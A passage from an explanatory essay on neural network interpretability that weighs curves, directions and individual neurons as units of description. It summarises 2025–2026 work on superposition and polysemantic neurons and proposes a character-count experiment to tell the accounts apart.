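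No setting is therefore both safe and sensitive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans detected responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. Probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so any method should at least do worse on these networks than on trained ones.

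### What a curve adds to a list of directions

Most of the curves found so far are less affected by this problem, because a linear map can find the flat subspace that contains the curve, and only the path inside it bends. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that curved shapes in networks mirror the structure of the world, such as the days of the week or, in models of genomes, the tree of life.

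Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaking is the strongest case for using curves as the unit of description. If character counts and line widths are described as curves, one rotation explains how they all match up. A list pairing each character-count direction with a line-width direction would also be accurate, but it wouldn't explain why the same offset recurs in every pair.

Directions have a different advantage because they don't require guessing what lies between two points. This matters if the weekdays are only seven separate states.

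### Why neurons have axes and the stream doesn't

Researchers have to find directions and curves with a separate method, such as PCA or an autoencoder, whereas the model's architecture defines its neurons. Whether individual neurons are meaningful units of description depends on the activation function.

Rotating the residual stream and every matrix connected to it doesn't change the model's output. Inside an MLP, however, a rotation can change what the layer computes, even if it is reversed afterward, because the activation function works on one coordinate at a time. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Training can therefore favor aligning particular quantities with neurons, although this doesn't guarantee that people will understand them.

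Early results were discouraging because many neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, and researchers turned to autoencoders to untangle it. Cammarata, who had helped find the original evidence, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a widely read essay from October 2026, that superposition was a misdiagnosis.

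Part of that evidence was a circuit in InceptionV1, an image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons for storage. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and that he never saw a second example. The other main evidence was the model's last layer, where almost none of the neurons made sense. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also got interpretable neurons in versions that differed 300-fold in size. If superposition were at work, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that mix unrelated concepts, but their neurons just covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car.

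For language models, Cammarata separates each neuron's positive and negative activations, which he calls its poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These percentages are a rough guide because, as he stresses, they depend on where one draws the line between one job and two. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to growth during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

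### Judging a neuron by its output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provided more systematic evidence in November. It examined what neurons add to the stream as well as what activates them, using the Jacobian lens to find which words each neuron's output vector promotes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output has the single function of promoting "John", which is both the Gospel author's name and the first word of the tool's name, John the Ripper.

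In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure doesn't rule out that a neuron serves one purpose in one text and an unrelated purpose in another. The John neuron also shows how loose the standard for related concepts can be. Its two Johns share only a name, so the neuron alone isn't enough to tell whether the model is representing hacking or the Bible.

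Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A fact usually depends on many neurons, but their concepts relate to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

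In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each run raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used these descriptions to distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, the descriptions were used to predict a neuron's activity token by token. Replacing the neuron's activity with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, but only where the neuron was strongly active.

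Sparse autoencoders have long had the advantage of needing few active entries at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that MLP neurons are equally sparse, which would remove a main reason for training a dictionary.

### Objections to neurons

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared sparsity across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters by measuring how many neurons each had to keep per token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. The number, rather than the share, is the relevant measure for explaining a single prediction.

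The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of this research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may leave out a rare but important case. Tigges and colleagues, who support the essay, partly concede this, finding that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and that descriptions work best for strong activations.

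*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained the image model AlexNet more completely and more clearly than its neurons did. This is weak evidence against Cammarata's view, because AlexNet is an old architecture and Cammarata attributes hard-to-interpret neurons to old architectures.

A more basic limit is that neurons exist only in MLPs. In Haiku, attention heads compute the character count and compare it with the line width, so a complete list of neurons would miss both steps. The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. In GPT-2 small, 12 layers of 3,072 neurons add a total of 36,864 vectors to a stream of 768 dimensions. That is 48 vectors per dimension, so most of them must overlap with others even if each neuron has only one function.

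Linsefors (2026) makes the same distinction in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects models to compress features in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in the neurons, because interference in both would create too much noise. If she is right, Cammarata's evidence and the earlier evidence for superposition concern different parts of the model, and neither refutes the other. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) make both of two neurons polysemantic, but the features are perpendicular, so they are not in superposition.

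### An experiment to separate them

The three descriptions make different predictions about values left out of the data used to fit them. Character counts in an open model such as Gemma 2 9B would be a good test, because they vary finely enough to leave out a range and the model uses them to decide where to break lines. A researcher could fit each description to text wrapped at several widths, leaving out all counts from 50 to 80. They could then use each description to set the model's internal count to 65 at an early layer and see where the model breaks the line.

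| Description | Where the point for 65 should be | What the model should do there |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | Where the fitted waves continue through the gap | Break the line as if the count were 65 |
| Separate directions | On no path that the other counts predict | Behave as for a blend of known counts, or erratically |
| Neurons | Anywhere that sets the right neurons | Change its answer only through those neurons |

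The two counts have to be far apart, because between neighbouring counts a straight mixture of two known points lands so close to the curve that the first two rows would match. Both methods should also replace the same share of the activation, which they did not do in the first comparison of curved and straight steering.

The third row needs a second step. Before the test, the researcher names the neurons that should respond to the count, using only their descriptions. The researcher then repeats the move along the curve while holding those neurons at their original values. If the line break no longer moves, the neurons account for the effect, and the curve summarizes what they respond to. If it still moves, the effect travels through attention heads or through neurons that nobody named. Haiku's boundary heads make the second result more likely for this task, while the 28 addition neurons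 suggest that neurons would account for the effect in arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues came closest to this comparison. They removed neurons and changed angles in the same layer, though only with greatly enlarged circles.

Running the test on new texts and on a copy of the model with random weights would guard against the overfitting that Sutter and colleagues describe. The same set-up could also be used to look for onion representations, in which the size of an activation determines which value it stands for. Doubling the part of an activation that stands for one feature should strengthen a linear feature without changing its meaning. If doubling it reliably turned one value into another, that would be the first known onion representation in a transformer.
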